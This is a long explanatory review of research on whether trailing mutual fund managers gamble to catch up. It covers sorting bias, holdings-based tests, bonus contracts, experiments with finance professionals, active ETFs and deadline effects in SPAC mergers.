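Standard tests treat each fund as independent evidence, but many funds own the same shares, and funds run by the same company may have especially similar portfolios. If technology shares do badly in the spring and become volatile in the autumn, dozens of funds that own them will fall behind and then look riskier at the same time. A researcher who counts these as dozens of separate decisions to take more risk will be far too confident in the result.

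Goriaev and colleagues used monthly returns from 811 US growth funds between 1976 and 1994 to show how large this problem is, splitting each year at the end of June. The share of funds that were both behind at midyear and above the median ratio was 25.01% over the full 19 years, but it ranged from 14% in 1978 to 35% in 1991. By the usual test, the share was significantly above 25% in five years and significantly below it in four.

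They then simulated 10,000 sets of returns in which no manager reacted to rank but funds' returns moved together as much as they did in reality. For 1991, the usual test put the probability of getting such a result by chance at less than 0.01%, while the simulations put it at about 4%. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that the 392 funds in that year's sample provided only as much information as about 28 independent funds. For 1980–91 as a whole, the probability rose from 0.01% to 22%. Only one year in 19 remained significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce.

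Brown and colleagues had reported a stronger effect among small and new funds. Goriaev and colleagues repeated the analysis for each group and found significant results in two of 19 years for each. A regression test on all funds also gave significant results in two years, 1978 and 1983, and in both years the better-performing funds had raised their risk more.

This weakens the original result but doesn't rule out that trailing managers gamble. By the same rough calculation, the share for 1980–91 would have had to reach about 28% to be distinguishable from chance. It was 26.86% in this sample, so a modest tournament effect could easily have gone undetected.

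Studies of other kinds of funds left the question open. *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* found no consistent evidence of a tournament among 422 British funds from 1989 to 2003, and *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, by Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, found none among global and international stock funds.

### Sorting bias

The wide swings from year to year could have a simpler cause in how researchers group funds. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argued that sorting funds by midyear return also unintentionally sorts them by risk. Unusually high or low risk tends to move back toward normal, so the funds in each group will change their volatility even if no manager cares about rank.

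Suppose there are 100 funds, and none of their managers looks at the rankings. In the first half of the year, 50 of the funds have a volatility of 18% and the other 50 have 12%. In the second half, volatility reverts to 15% for all of them.

Suppose the stock market rises in the first half. Riskier funds tend to gain more in a rising market, so 35 of the 50 high-risk funds finish June above the median, along with 15 of the low-risk ones. In a falling market, 15 high-risk funds and 35 low-risk ones finish above the median.

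| | Market rises in first half | Market falls in first half |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk funds among the 50 trailing | 15 | 35 |
| Low-risk funds among the 50 trailing | 35 | 15 |
| Trailing funds' average volatility, first half | 13.8% | 16.2% |
| Trailing funds' average volatility, second half | 15% | 15% |
| Share of all funds that are trailing and above the median ratio | 35% | 15% |

Trailing managers seem to take more risk after a good spring and less after a bad one. The two shares at the bottom are close to the highest and lowest that Goriaev and colleagues found, so sorting bias alone could in principle produce swings that large. Assibey-Yeboah and Jiao likewise found that the bias created the appearance of a tournament, which was closely linked to rising and falling markets.

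After correcting for the bias, Schwarz found that managers who were behind at midyear increased risk in the second half, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first. This supports Brown and colleagues' original claim and is the strongest reply to Busse. Schwarz calls the change an increase in risk, but his correction for drift compares a fund's volatility with what it would otherwise have been, so his result is better evidence for a relative increase than for an outright one.

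*A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) shows that including first-half volatility in the regression removes most of the bias and works as well as Schwarz's more complex method. The regression then in effect compares funds that started with the same risk. In the example, the leading and trailing funds that began at 18% both end at 15%, so rank has no effect.

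But sorting bias can't be the whole reason for the mixed findings, because some studies had used this control long before Schwarz wrote, and they disagreed too. Goriaev and colleagues describe two from the 1990s. Koski and Pontiff found that trailing funds raised their risk more, among 798 funds. Chevalier and Ellison found the opposite in the returns of 449 funds, although they got the expected result when they estimated risk from the shares the funds held.

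### Did the managers make the trades?

A fund can become riskier without its manager doing anything if the shares it already owns become more volatile. Shares tend to become more volatile after they fall, and a fund that is behind may own many that have fallen.

Karoui and Meier separated the two causes using the holdings of 5,565 actively managed US stock funds from 1991 to 2010. For each fund, they calculated how volatile returns would have been in the second half of the year if the manager had kept the portfolio from the previous December. They attributed to trading the difference between that figure and the fund's actual volatility.

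Changes in volatility that would have happened without any trading accounted for 66% of the variation in how funds' volatility changed. The part due to trading was not significantly related to midyear rank, either over the full 20 years or in either decade. The basic test also gave similar results for active funds and for 570 index funds, whose managers have little room to gamble because they must copy a stock index. The pattern was stronger among individual shares, which have no fund manager, so the test probably doesn't measure managers' ambition.

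Karoui and Meier's results for active funds' overall volatility also changed direction, with better-ranked funds raising their risk more in the 1990s and worse-ranked funds doing so in the 2000s. Over both decades together, moving up a tenth of the rankings went with a fall of 0.06 percentage points in monthly volatility, which they consider economically insignificant. The difference between the very bottom and the very top is not quite so small, at about 2 percentage points of annual volatility, but little of it seems to come from trades made after midyear.

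However, Karoui and Meier say they can't rule out that managers saw their funds becoming riskier and chose to leave them alone. They also found that trades made in the first half of the year had a small effect in the direction the tournament theory predicts.

In *Mutual Fund Risk*, Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009) tried to identify managers' intentions more directly. They inferred trades from the reported holdings of 3,142 funds between 1991 and 2006, then measured how much each share contributed to its fund's risk. They treated an increase in risk as deliberate if the manager mainly bought the riskiest shares and sold the safest. They found weak evidence that trailing managers deliberately reduced their funds' volatility. Many more managers traded to stay close to the market than to move away from it, and past performance did not predict which they did.

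Swedroe's *Underperformance Can Mean More Risk* describes some contrary evidence from a study of active share, the part of a portfolio that differs from its benchmark index. Funds with poor results so far in the year raised their active share and took on more fund-specific risk, and the effect was strongest among those close behind the winners. The added risk did not improve their fourth-quarter rankings on average. It raised their chance of moving up but occasionally led to a severe fall.

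### Why a leader may need a large lead

Most of these studies looked for a reaction from trailing managers. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should have studied the leaders instead. Unlike in the two-fund game, a small lead may not be worth protecting when several funds compete for one prize, because the leader has to beat the luckiest rival.

Suppose two trailing funds are tied, and each takes the maximum risk, a standard deviation of 10 points over the rest of the year. The leader can either take no risk or match theirs. The table gives the leader's chance of winning, assuming returns are independent and follow a bell curve.

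| Lead over both rivals | Leader takes no risk | Leader takes maximum risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 34% | 39% |
| 5 points | 48% | 48% |
| 10 points | 71% | 63% |
| 15 points | 87% | 77% |

A leader who is 2 points ahead does better by continuing to gamble. Protecting the lead becomes the better choice at a little over 5 points, and this threshold rises with the number of rivals. Against nine rivals, a leader with a 5-point lead would win only 4% of the time by trying to protect it, but more than 10% of the time by gambling.

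The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, because the rivals' returns have less time to spread out. If the example starts with three months left, the standard deviation of the rivals' returns would be 5.8 points with one month left, and a lead of about 3 points would be enough for a fund to cut risk. So the model predicts that the funds with the largest leads will cut risk first, and that other leading funds will do the same as December approaches.

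In this model, all managers take maximum risk from January in the hope of gaining a large lead that they can then protect, so those who fall behind cannot raise their risk further. In their 2011 draft, Chen and colleagues suggest two situations in which trailing managers would raise risk later. Able managers might start cautiously and then need to catch up with a lucky rival, or risk might lower the average return, so that managers avoid it until they have no better option. The second situation seems realistic for funds that pay trading costs.

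The single prize is a simplification, because new money goes to many highly ranked funds. Chen and colleagues argue that the same logic holds when managers compete for a place in the top fifth, and then compare a fund with the one at the 80th percentile.

### Testing it on 58,419 fund-years

Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily returns from 1999 to 2022. Their sample has 58,419 fund-years (one fund in one year), divided into 288 contests between funds of the same style. They defined leading funds as the top fifth at the end of June and trailing funds as the bottom fifth. They then measured the change in each fund's annualized volatility from the first half of the year to the second.

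Leading funds cut their volatility by 0.421 percentage points more than funds in the middle, and trailing funds cut theirs by 0.337 points more. These differences are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%. Chen and colleagues also removed the part of each return that came from the market and from common tilts toward small companies, cheap companies or recent winners. The average volatility of what remained was only 4.7%. On that measure, leading funds cut risk by 0.560 points more than the middle, and trailing funds by 0.120 points more.

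Larger leads also went with larger cuts in total volatility, with each extra point of lead associated with a further cut of 0.631 points. The median leading fund was 1.53 points above the 80th percentile, and a fund at the 95th percentile of leads was 3.35 points above it. The difference between these two leads implies an extra cut of about 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues use the example of a fund that has a 10% lead and cuts its volatility by 6.31 points, but a lead that large is far outside the usual range.

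Chen and colleagues repeated the test with later starting dates, re-ranking the funds each time. The table shows the percentage-point change in volatility relative to funds in the middle of the ranking.

| Rank at the start of the later period | From July | From October | From November | From December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.25 | −2.27 |
| Next 5% | +0.01 | −0.80 | −0.94 | −1.14 |
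| Rest of the top fifth | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| All leading funds | −0.42 | −0.72 | −0.77 | −0.82 |
| Trailing funds | −0.34 | +0.06 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| Trailing funds, without market and style effects | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

In July, nearly all of the risk reduction among leading funds came from the top 5%. The next 5% did not cut risk until later in the year, as one would expect if a smaller lead becomes safe when less time remains. This timing is the best evidence for the model, because a general tendency for high-ranked funds to cut risk wouldn't obviously produce it.

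Chen and colleagues write that the trailing funds' change becomes indistinguishable from zero late in the year, which is true of the adjusted figures. But in total volatility, the November increase of 0.20 points is statistically significant at the 1% level, and the December figure of 0.09 is borderline. Trailing managers may therefore have taken slightly more market or style risk than the middle group in those two months, but there is no sign of the fund-specific bets that would best help them overtake rivals.

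Their model doesn't explain why trailing funds cut risk in July. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers may fear dismissal. Sorting bias could also explain it. A manager who makes large, unusual bets is likely to finish June near the top or bottom. If those bets then shrink toward normal size, volatility will fall at both extremes, and most for the funds furthest from the middle, which matches the July data.

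Chen and colleagues reply that the effect of distance is about three times as strong for leading funds as for trailing ones, which simple drift would not explain. This is a fair point, but their regressions leave out first-half volatility, the control that Karoui and Meier recommend. Including it would have answered the objection more directly.

A few extreme funds may also have a large influence on the results. After the adjustment for market and style, nine out of ten fund-years had a volatility between 1.7% and 9.9%, but the standard deviation across all fund-years was 8 points, so some funds must have been far more volatile than the rest. Adding the size of each fund's lead or deficit to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from 2% to 43%, a surprisingly large increase given that most leads were under 4 points.

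Goriaev and colleagues' objection applies here too. Chen and colleagues compare funds only with others of the same style in the same year, which removes movements that the whole group shares, but their margins of error don't account for leading funds owning the same successful shares in a given year. The 58,419 fund-years come from 24 calendar years, so the results are probably less certain than the sample size suggests.

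### Who changed their risk?

Investors in a fund can face less risk even when the fund's risk rises relative to other funds. Outside the 2008 financial crisis, volatility in Chen and colleagues' middle group fell by 1.98 points between the two halves of a typical year. Adding the changes relative to that group gives a fall of 2.40 points for leading funds and 2.32 for trailing ones. Trailing managers did not raise risk outright, and at midyear they barely raised it relative to the leaders. From December the gap was wider, with falls of 5.23 points for leading funds and 4.31 for trailing ones, but most of that gap came from the leaders' extra caution.

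| | Trailing funds raise risk outright | Trailing funds raise risk relative to leading funds | Leading funds lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Both groups rose, so the cause is unclear | Yes, mostly in 1986–91 | No |
| Busse | No support | No, in daily returns | No support |
| Goriaev and colleagues | Not tested | No more than chance would produce | Not tested |
| Schwarz | Yes, by his account | Yes, after correcting for sorting bias | Not tested separately |
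| Karoui and Meier | Not tested separately | In the 2000s but not the 1990s, and not through later trades | Not tested separately |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Slightly in July, more by December | Yes, mainly those with large leads |

Brown and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both find that trailing funds are riskier than leading ones late in the year, but the consequences for investors depend on which managers change their risk. Gambling by trailing managers adds to their investors' risk. If leading managers play safe, their investors bear less risk than before, but they are probably paying for active management from a manager who no longer takes many active positions.

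## Job risk, pay contracts and experiments with finance professionals

A fund manager who is behind in June may take more risk if their employer is growing and pays large bonuses, but less if it is about to close its weakest funds. A study that sorts managers only by rank puts both kinds in the same group, where their choices may cancel out. Some researchers have therefore examined managers' job risk and pay contracts, and others have run experiments with finance professionals in which they could vary rank and pay separately.

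### A bonus to gain and a job to lose

In the earlier example of a manager who is 5 points behind with three months left, doubling the fund's risk added 15 percentage points to the chance of catching up and 13.6 to the chance of finishing at least 15 points behind. Suppose the manager gets a bonus for catching up and loses their job for finishing 15 points behind. With invented amounts, the choice might look like this:

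| | Rising market | Falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for catching up | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of losing the job | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected bonus gained by doubling risk | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected cost of the added risk of dismissal | $41,000 | $82,000 |
| Net effect of gambling | +$34,000 | −$67,000 |

Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that when real markets fall, managers can expect smaller bonuses and dismissal hurts them more. Investors put little new money into funds after a fall, so even a top-ranked fund grows slowly and its company has less to spend on bonuses. Companies also close more funds, mainly poor performers, and open fewer new ones, which makes it harder for a dismissed manager to find another job. Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found that managers were more likely to lose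 their jobs after a bad year for the market, and Kempf and colleagues found the same in their own data.

To test the effect on risk, they used the portfolios of US stock funds from 1980 to 2003 (18,924 fund-years). They calculated how volatile each fund's second-half portfolio would have been if every share had stayed as volatile as in the first half. The difference between that figure and the fund's first-half volatility shows how much risk the manager added or removed by changing the portfolio. They counted the market as falling if it was down for the year at midyear, which happened in seven of the 24 years.

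In rising markets, trailing managers increased risk more than leading ones. In falling markets, the best-ranked managers increased risk by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-ranked, compared with an average volatility of 15.2%. For each extra 10 points of market return by midyear, the worst-ranked managers' risk rose by about one more point relative to the best-ranked. Results from 17 individual years supported the theory at conventional levels of significance, and only one year's results significantly contradicted it. When Kempf and colleagues combined all 24 years, rank seemed to have no effect.

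This might explain why Brown and colleagues found a tournament only in the second half of their period. The market was down at midyear in two of the six years from 1980 to 1985, and in none of the next six. But the other four years in the earlier period were rising years, so some sign of a tournament should have appeared in them.

Sorting bias is a bigger difficulty because it produces the same reversal. Using portfolios removes the part of the bias caused by changes in the shares' volatility, but not the part caused by managers returning to their normal level of risk.

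Kempf and colleagues' main regressions don't control for first-half risk. Their result does survive a control for unexpected first-half risk, which partly answers the objection. However, Schwarz's corrected results did not reverse in falling markets. The evidence that falling markets threaten managers' jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that managers respond by cutting risk.

### When the job is already at risk

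Fear of dismissal can also encourage gambling. Suppose a company fires any manager who finishes at least 15 points behind. Doubling the fund's risk makes dismissal more likely for a manager who is 5 points behind. But a manager who is 20 points behind will be fired unless the fund recovers more than 5 points, so doubling its risk cuts the chance of dismissal from 84% to 69%.

Kempf and colleagues left such extreme cases out of their theory, arguing that only a short-sighted manager would gamble to save a job, because a disastrous year could rule out another one in the industry. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* instead describes a roughly U-shaped pattern, in which managers well ahead of their peers and managers well behind them are more likely to increase relative risk. A straight-line comparison of trailing and leading managers could miss this pattern,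 since the two ends of the U would offset each other. At any given level of performance, managers at greater risk of losing their jobs take less risk.

### Bonuses for beating a benchmark

Most managers are employees, and their contracts differ from the one between the fund company and its investors. If a US fund company charges investors extra for good performance, it must also charge them less for bad performance. Employees' bonuses face no such rule. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, cite a finding that more than 79% of managers receive variable pay based on how their fund performs against a benchmark, such as a stock index. They earn more for beating it but pay no penalty for falling short. Lee and colleagues represent the bonus as:

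Bonus = the larger of zero and (fund's return − benchmark's return)

A bonus for beating a benchmark works like an option to swap the benchmark's return for the fund's. Extra risk adds the most to the option's value when the two returns are equal. It adds less when a manager is far behind and will probably get no bonus either way. It also adds less when a manager is far ahead and will probably get a bonus anyway, because extra risk could reduce that bonus nearly as much as increase it.

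Suppose a manager earns a bonus of $100,000 for each point the fund finishes above the benchmark. The table shows how much the expected bonus rises if the manager doubles the volatility of the fund's return relative to the benchmark. Doubling it raises the standard deviation from 5 points to 10 with three months left, and from 2.9 to 5.8 with one month left.

| Current gap, ahead or behind | Gain with three months left | Gain with one month left |
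|---|---|---|
| Level with the benchmark | $199,000 | $115,000 |
| 5 points | $156,000 | $57,000 |
| 10 points | $79,000 | $10,000 |

A manager slightly ahead of the benchmark has just as much reason to take risk as one slightly behind, unlike in the two-fund tournament, where the leader plays safe. As the deadline nears, the incentive to take risk becomes concentrated among managers close to the benchmark. A manager 10 points away gains 40% as much from extra risk as one who is level with three months left, but only about 8% as much with one month left.

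Lee and colleagues tested the prediction about distance on the daily returns of 3,265 US stock funds between 2000 and 2013. They used the funds' disclosures to sort managers into those with a clearly defined benchmark, those with a vague one and those with no performance pay. Funds close to their benchmark at midyear increased their volatility most. The effect was strongest where the benchmark was clear and absent among managers without performance pay. It also disappeared when the researchers assigned benchmarks at random.

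The comparison between contracts is valuable because sorting bias should affect funds however they pay their managers. Measures of the incentive to attract new money also had no significant effect once Lee and colleagues accounted for distance from the benchmark. This suggests that many earlier researchers studied the wrong reward. Those who studied rank and flows treated managers as if they collected the fund's fees, but managers may care more about their bonus contracts.

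Lee and colleagues matched funds that had performance pay with similar funds that didn't, but this isn't enough to call the effect causal, as they do. Companies that offer bonuses may also hire more ambitious managers, and matching on recorded characteristics can't rule this out. The contracts also don't create a single deadline. The median manager's pay depends on results over as long as three years, although more than 90% of the contracts also base a significant part of the bonus on one year.

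Managers with more of their own money in the fund shifted risk less. Lee and colleagues also found that funds with extremely poor returns increased their risk, and they attribute this to managers trying to save their jobs. These results suggest that managers modestly behind the benchmark may gamble for a bonus and those disastrously behind may gamble to avoid dismissal, while those in between have less reason to gamble.

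### A wider gap without a more volatile fund

A bonus for beating a benchmark depends on the gap between the two returns, which can become more volatile even if the fund itself doesn't. Chen and Pennacchi (2009) distinguished a fund's total volatility from the volatility of its deviation from the benchmark, known as tracking error. If the benchmark has volatility σ, the fund moves by β% for every 1% move in the benchmark, and the manager's own bets add independent volatility s, then:

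Total volatility = √(β²σ² + s²)

Tracking error = √((β − 1)²σ² + s²)

The next table assumes that the benchmark has a volatility of 20%.

| Portfolio | β | s | Total volatility | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the benchmark | 1 | 3% | 20.2% | 3% |
| More of the manager's own bets | 1 | 10% | 22.4% | 10% |
| The same bets, with some cash | 0.8 | 10% | 18.9% | 10.8% |

A manager who moves from the first portfolio to the third more than triples the fund's tracking error while reducing its volatility. A trailing manager has a reason to make this move because a fund that copies the benchmark will stay behind it.

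In Chen and Pennacchi's model, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the incentive to shift risk keeps growing as relative performance gets worse. Lee and colleagues instead find that, apart from the extreme losers, the incentive is strongest near the benchmark.

The distinction matters for the dispute over fund volatility because a researcher who measures only total volatility, as Busse did, could miss a large increase in tracking error. But studies with better measures still disagree. The study of active share that Swedroe describes found an increase among trailing funds, while Chen and colleagues' adjusted figures showed none.

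### What the extra risk costs

Extra risk costs investors money on average if the manager pays too much for risky shares or trades too often. Lee and colleagues used a method from Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2011) to estimate that risk-shifting linked to managers' contracts costs investors about $26 billion a year. This estimate is much less certain than a count of fees would be, because it depends on whether they correctly identified which changes in risk came from the contracts.

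Overpaying for risky shares could account for some of the loss. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes research by Han, Roussanov and Ruan on US shares from 1982 to 2018. They found that funds trailing their peers bid up the prices of high-risk shares, which later returned too little to justify their risk. Investors in these funds therefore take more risk and can expect too little return for it.

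The researchers checked this explanation using a change in how the ratings company Morningstar ranked funds. Morningstar ranked all stock funds together until June 2002, then began ranking them within styles such as large value companies. Before the change, the poor returns appeared among S&P 500 shares that trailing funds held and that were especially sensitive to the whole market. Afterward, that pattern disappeared and a new one emerged within each style, as expected if managers were trying to beat whichever funds Morningstar compared them with. The dot-com crash was also ending around then, so the change in rankings may not be the only cause. Still, a general taste for risky shares wouldn't explain why the pattern moved to the new categories.

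### Funds that gain from a terrible week

Investors can trade shares in an exchange-traded fund (ETF) throughout the day, like shares in a company. In an active ETF, a manager picks the investments. Huang, Nair and Schwarz (2026), in *Active ETFs as Attention Assets*, compared 909 active US stock ETFs with active mutual funds between 2015 and 2023 and found that the ETFs attracted attention and money after extreme weeks, whether good or bad.

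| Response from investors | Each point worse, among the worst fifth of ETFs | Each point better, among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches for the ETF | +1.8% | +1.6% |
| Number of shares bought by small investors | +7.1% | +11.3% |
| New money in a month, as a share of the fund | about +0.1 points | +0.9 points |

An extremely good week attracts far more money from investors than an extremely bad one, but both can attract more than an ordinary week. Over a quarter or a year, terrible returns no longer attract money, though they don't lead investors to withdraw much either. A manager who attracts money with one extreme week can therefore keep much of it through a long run of poor results.

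Funds in the worst and best fifths of the weekly ranking were more volatile over the following month. Their daily volatility averaged 1.22% and 1.19% respectively, compared with 0.92% to 0.98% for the rest. When Huang and colleagues ranked funds by their return over the past year, only the worst fifth was unusually volatile. They interpret the weekly pattern as funds seeking attention and the yearly pattern as the usual tournament, in which the worst performers keep risk high to avoid closure.

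These figures measure levels of risk, though, and could arise even if managers never changed their portfolios, because volatile funds reach both ends of a weekly ranking more often. A volatile fund that also loses money steadily will finish the year near the bottom. To show that managers respond to rank, researchers would have to follow the same funds and see whether their risk rises after they fall behind.

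The comparison with mutual funds is better evidence that incentives affect risk-taking. The part of active ETFs' volatility that came from their own bets was 34% to 39% higher than in mutual funds of similar size, style and fees. The ETFs also concentrated more of their money in a few industries. But the ETF managers had spent less time in the industry, and most had never run a mutual fund, so inexperience may explain some of the gap.

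Investors in these ETFs earned 0.46% a month after fees, compared with 0.63% in mutual funds. An extreme week can bring in money at any time of year, so the ETFs' managers have an incentive to keep volatility high all year, even without a deadline, and less reason to wait until autumn to gamble.

### Showing professionals their rank

A fund manager who falls behind may face a smaller bonus, a greater risk of dismissal and hurt pride all at once. Fund data can't easily separate these motives. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) separated them with an investment game played by 252 finance professionals and, for smaller stakes, 432 students. The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), which covers fewer professionals (204) but the same number of students. The professionals included traders,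 fund managers and private bankers who regularly made investment decisions.

Each professional started with €90 and played eight rounds in a group of six. In each round, they divided their money between a safe asset that paid 1.5% and a risky one that returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow to put up to 200% of their wealth in the risky asset. The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions:

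- **No ranking:** Players saw only their own results, and their pay depended on their final wealth.
- **Ranking shown:** Pay worked the same way, but after each round players saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth and rank.
- **Tournament pay:** Players saw the same table, but the top three split the group's total wealth in shares of a half, a third and a sixth. The bottom three got nothing.

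To afford larger stakes, the researchers held a draw that gave each player a one-in-five chance of receiving their winnings from the game. Professionals who won the draw received €146 on average for about 20 minutes' work.

| | No ranking | Ranking shown | Tournament pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' average share in the risky asset | 88% | 104% | 111% |
| Students' average share in the risky asset | 74% | 77% | 105% |
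| Change for each place lower in the ranking, professionals | −2.8 points (not significant) | +5.7 points | +7.8 points |
| Change for each place lower in the ranking, students | +1.0 points (not significant) | +1.6 points (not significant) | +10.5 points |

Professionals in first place put about 95% of their wealth in the risky asset whether or not they could see the ranking. Those in the bottom three places put in 116% to 120% when they could see it, roughly 30 percentage points more than professionals in the same places who couldn't. For someone with €80 left, that meant investing an extra €24 in the risky asset. On average this added 50 cents to their wealth in the next round, but it also raised the standard deviation by €3.80.

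Once the professionals could see the ranking table, tying their pay to rank changed their average risk little. Students hardly reacted to the table until it determined their pay, and then those who were behind took much more risk. Convex pay is therefore enough to make students gamble when they are behind, but professionals may gamble just because they can see that they are losing.

The professionals also cared more about winning. On average, they rated the importance of being the best at what they did at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for students. Each extra point was associated with about 11 percentage points more in the risky asset among professionals, but with no clear difference among students. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019), a later study of 330 professionals and 864 students, found that publicly naming the winners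 or losers made little difference to professionals. They seem to want to do well in their own eyes, so an employer that abolished bonuses but kept circulating a league table might not reduce gambling much.

The experiment avoids several problems with fund data. The researchers saw each player's choice directly instead of inferring it from a few months of returns. The risky asset was equally volatile in every round, so a player's risk could not drift upward by itself. Habitual gamblers may have been more likely to end up in last place, but that would also have happened in the groups without a ranking, where players in lower places took no more risk than the others.

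### Random ranks and clients' money

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, reported an online experiment with 805 US finance professionals. In each round, a computer randomly assigned each player a place in a group of six, so rank did not depend on earlier choices. Starting wealth fell from $54.00 at the top to $31.50 at the bottom, in steps of $4.50. Players then chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18.

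Both options were worth $2.25 on average, so taking more risk did not raise the expected return, unlike in the earlier game. The safe payment covered only half the gap to the next place. Winning the gamble moved a professional up two places, and losing it moved them down four. Professionals nearer the bottom gambled more than those nearer the top, even though people with less money usually take fewer risks in experiments.

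Some of the professionals were investing for clients, who had put in their own money and agreed in writing to cover any losses. Professionals who were behind took more risk with this money too, and the effect was about as strong as when they invested for themselves under the same kind of pay. Making the client more visible did not remove the effect. It appeared weaker when professionals received a flat fee, though the evidence was tentative. These findings are closer to risk-shifting than the 2018 result, because clients bore the losses when professionals gambled to improve their own rank.

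Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) also found in an experiment that participants who were behind took significantly more risk than the front runners, and took more the further behind they were.

However, the players in Kirchler and colleagues' games could not lose their jobs. Under tournament pay, fourth place and last place both paid nothing, so a player in fourth had no reason to fear falling further. Real managers sometimes have reason to fear it, especially in a falling market. The experiments provide good evidence that being behind can make professionals take more risk, but they probably overstate how often this happens when a bad result could end a career.

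### Eight rounds for everyone

The investment game varied whether players saw their rank and whether it affected their pay, but not the number of rounds, which was always eight. The main analysis combined decisions from rounds two to eight, so the estimated effect of rank is an average over those rounds and doesn't show whether trailing players took more risk near the end. In the online game, players joined a new group and got a new random rank after every decision, so they could never catch up in later rounds.

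Researchers could test the effect of a deadline by randomly giving players who are equally far behind either one more round or six. If the players gamble toward a fixed target, as in the earlier theory, and want the same chance of reaching it, those with one round left need about 2.4 times as much volatility per round as those with six.

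## Evidence from SPAC mergers: are late deals worse?

SPACs come closer to the comparison that the investment games lacked, because some sponsors announce a merger within three months of listing and others take almost the full two years. If deadlines lower sponsors' standards, mergers announced near the liquidation deadline should turn out worse than earlier ones. Researchers have found this in three samples, from the 2000s to the 2020s. But nobody assigned sponsors to finish early or late, so the slow ones may differ from the rest in other ways.

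### The best time to announce a deal

Dimitrova studied 73 acquisitions that SPACs completed between 2004 and 2010. Investors who bought at the listing and held for four years lost 51.9% on average, while other companies that listed in the same year gained 8.5%. She subtracted the average four-year return of that year's other new listings from each SPAC's return, then related the result to the time between the SPAC's listing and the announcement of its deal. Her regressions cover 67 deals. Instead of setting a cut-off for late mergers, they use the logarithm of the number of days, along with its square, so that the estimated return can rise with time and then fall.

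The estimates followed that pattern, an inverted U. A deal at the deadline returned 8.8% less on average than one at the best time. Her coefficients, averaged over seven versions of the regression, put the best time at 11 to 12 months after listing. They also imply these gaps:

| Deal announced after | Predicted four-year return compared with the best time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 51 points lower |
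| 6 months | 11 points lower |
| 12 months | less than 1 point lower |
| 18 months | 7 points lower |
| 24 months | 17 points lower |

The 8.8% figure corresponds to a deal announced about 19 months after listing, just past the usual 18-month deadline for these SPACs to announce one.

On these estimates, very early deals did much worse than very late ones, which deadline pressure can't explain. Dimitrova suggests that some sponsors buy the first company they can to secure their shares. Her way of measuring returns may also contribute to the gap. She followed every SPAC for four years from its listing, so one that merged early spent more of that time as an operating company, and merged companies lost 41% on average in their first year. A SPAC that merged late kept its money safely in trust for up to half of the four years. This would make late deals look better relative to early ones, so lateness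 could hurt returns more than the table shows.

The figures for 3 and 24 months also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because few deals came that early or that late. The squared term, which makes the curve bend downward, was significant at the 5% level in four of the seven versions and only at the 10% level in the other three.

Dimitrova found the same shape in announcement returns, which measure the share price's movement around the news, minus the market's. For these returns, the best time was earlier, at about six or seven months. She also points to a parallel in private equity, where funds have a fixed period to invest, usually five years. Degeorge, Martin and Phalippou found that when these funds bought companies from one another late in that period, the deals did worse than similar purchases made earlier.

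### Underwriters who get paid only if a deal closes

Underwriters' deferred fees could encourage bad mergers too. About a third of the merged SPACs in Dimitrova's sample had paid the whole fee at the listing, and the rest had deferred part of it. Four-year returns were 47.9 percentage points lower for the SPACs that had deferred part of the fee, a far bigger gap than she found for late deals, and their announcement returns were 4 to 6 points lower.

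This suggests that pay contingent on closing matters as well as the deadline. Underwriters with deferred fees advised on the merger 63% of the time, compared with 16% for those without, and some introduced the target to the sponsor. However, SPACs whose underwriter had both deferred fees and the advisory role did no worse than those with deferred fees alone, even though underwriters with both had the strongest motive and the best opportunity to push a bad deal. Deferral also became much more common between 2003 and 2008, so SPACs with deferred fees were more likely to be looking for targets during the financial crisis. Comparing each SPAC with companies that listed in the same year only partly corrects for this.

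Dimitrova found more direct signs that sponsors pushed deals through. She called a deal bad if the SPAC's shares traded below their trust value on the day of the shareholder vote, and 43 of 64 deals were bad by this measure. Sponsors bought extra shares on the open market before the vote in 25 of the 43 bad deals, but in only 7 of the 21 good ones. Under the stricter rules of the time, buying out dissenting shareholders could save a merger.

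About a quarter of the deals were worth close to the required minimum of 80% of the SPAC's net assets, and their announcement returns were 6.3 percentage points lower than those of other deals. Dimitrova suspects that some sponsors overpaid for small companies to meet the requirement. However, these deals did not do significantly worse over four years.

### Announcement returns since 2012

From around 2010, SPAC shareholders could vote for a merger and still redeem their shares, and sponsors put more money into the trust. *SPAC merger announcement returns and subsequent performance* (Kiesel, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2022) covers 236 mergers announced from January 2012 onward and completed by July 2021. Announcement returns averaged 7.4% over five days, compared with 1.5% over three days for Dimitrova's completed deals.

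Kiesel and colleagues found that the longer a sponsor had taken to announce a deal, the smaller the announcement return, so returns declined over the SPAC's life rather than following an inverted U. SPACs that announced sooner also tended to do better in the long run, although the average merged company trailed the market by 14.1% over the following year. The researchers suggest that investors may interpret a slow deal differently in a hot market, as a sign that the sponsor has had to settle for an unsuitable target.

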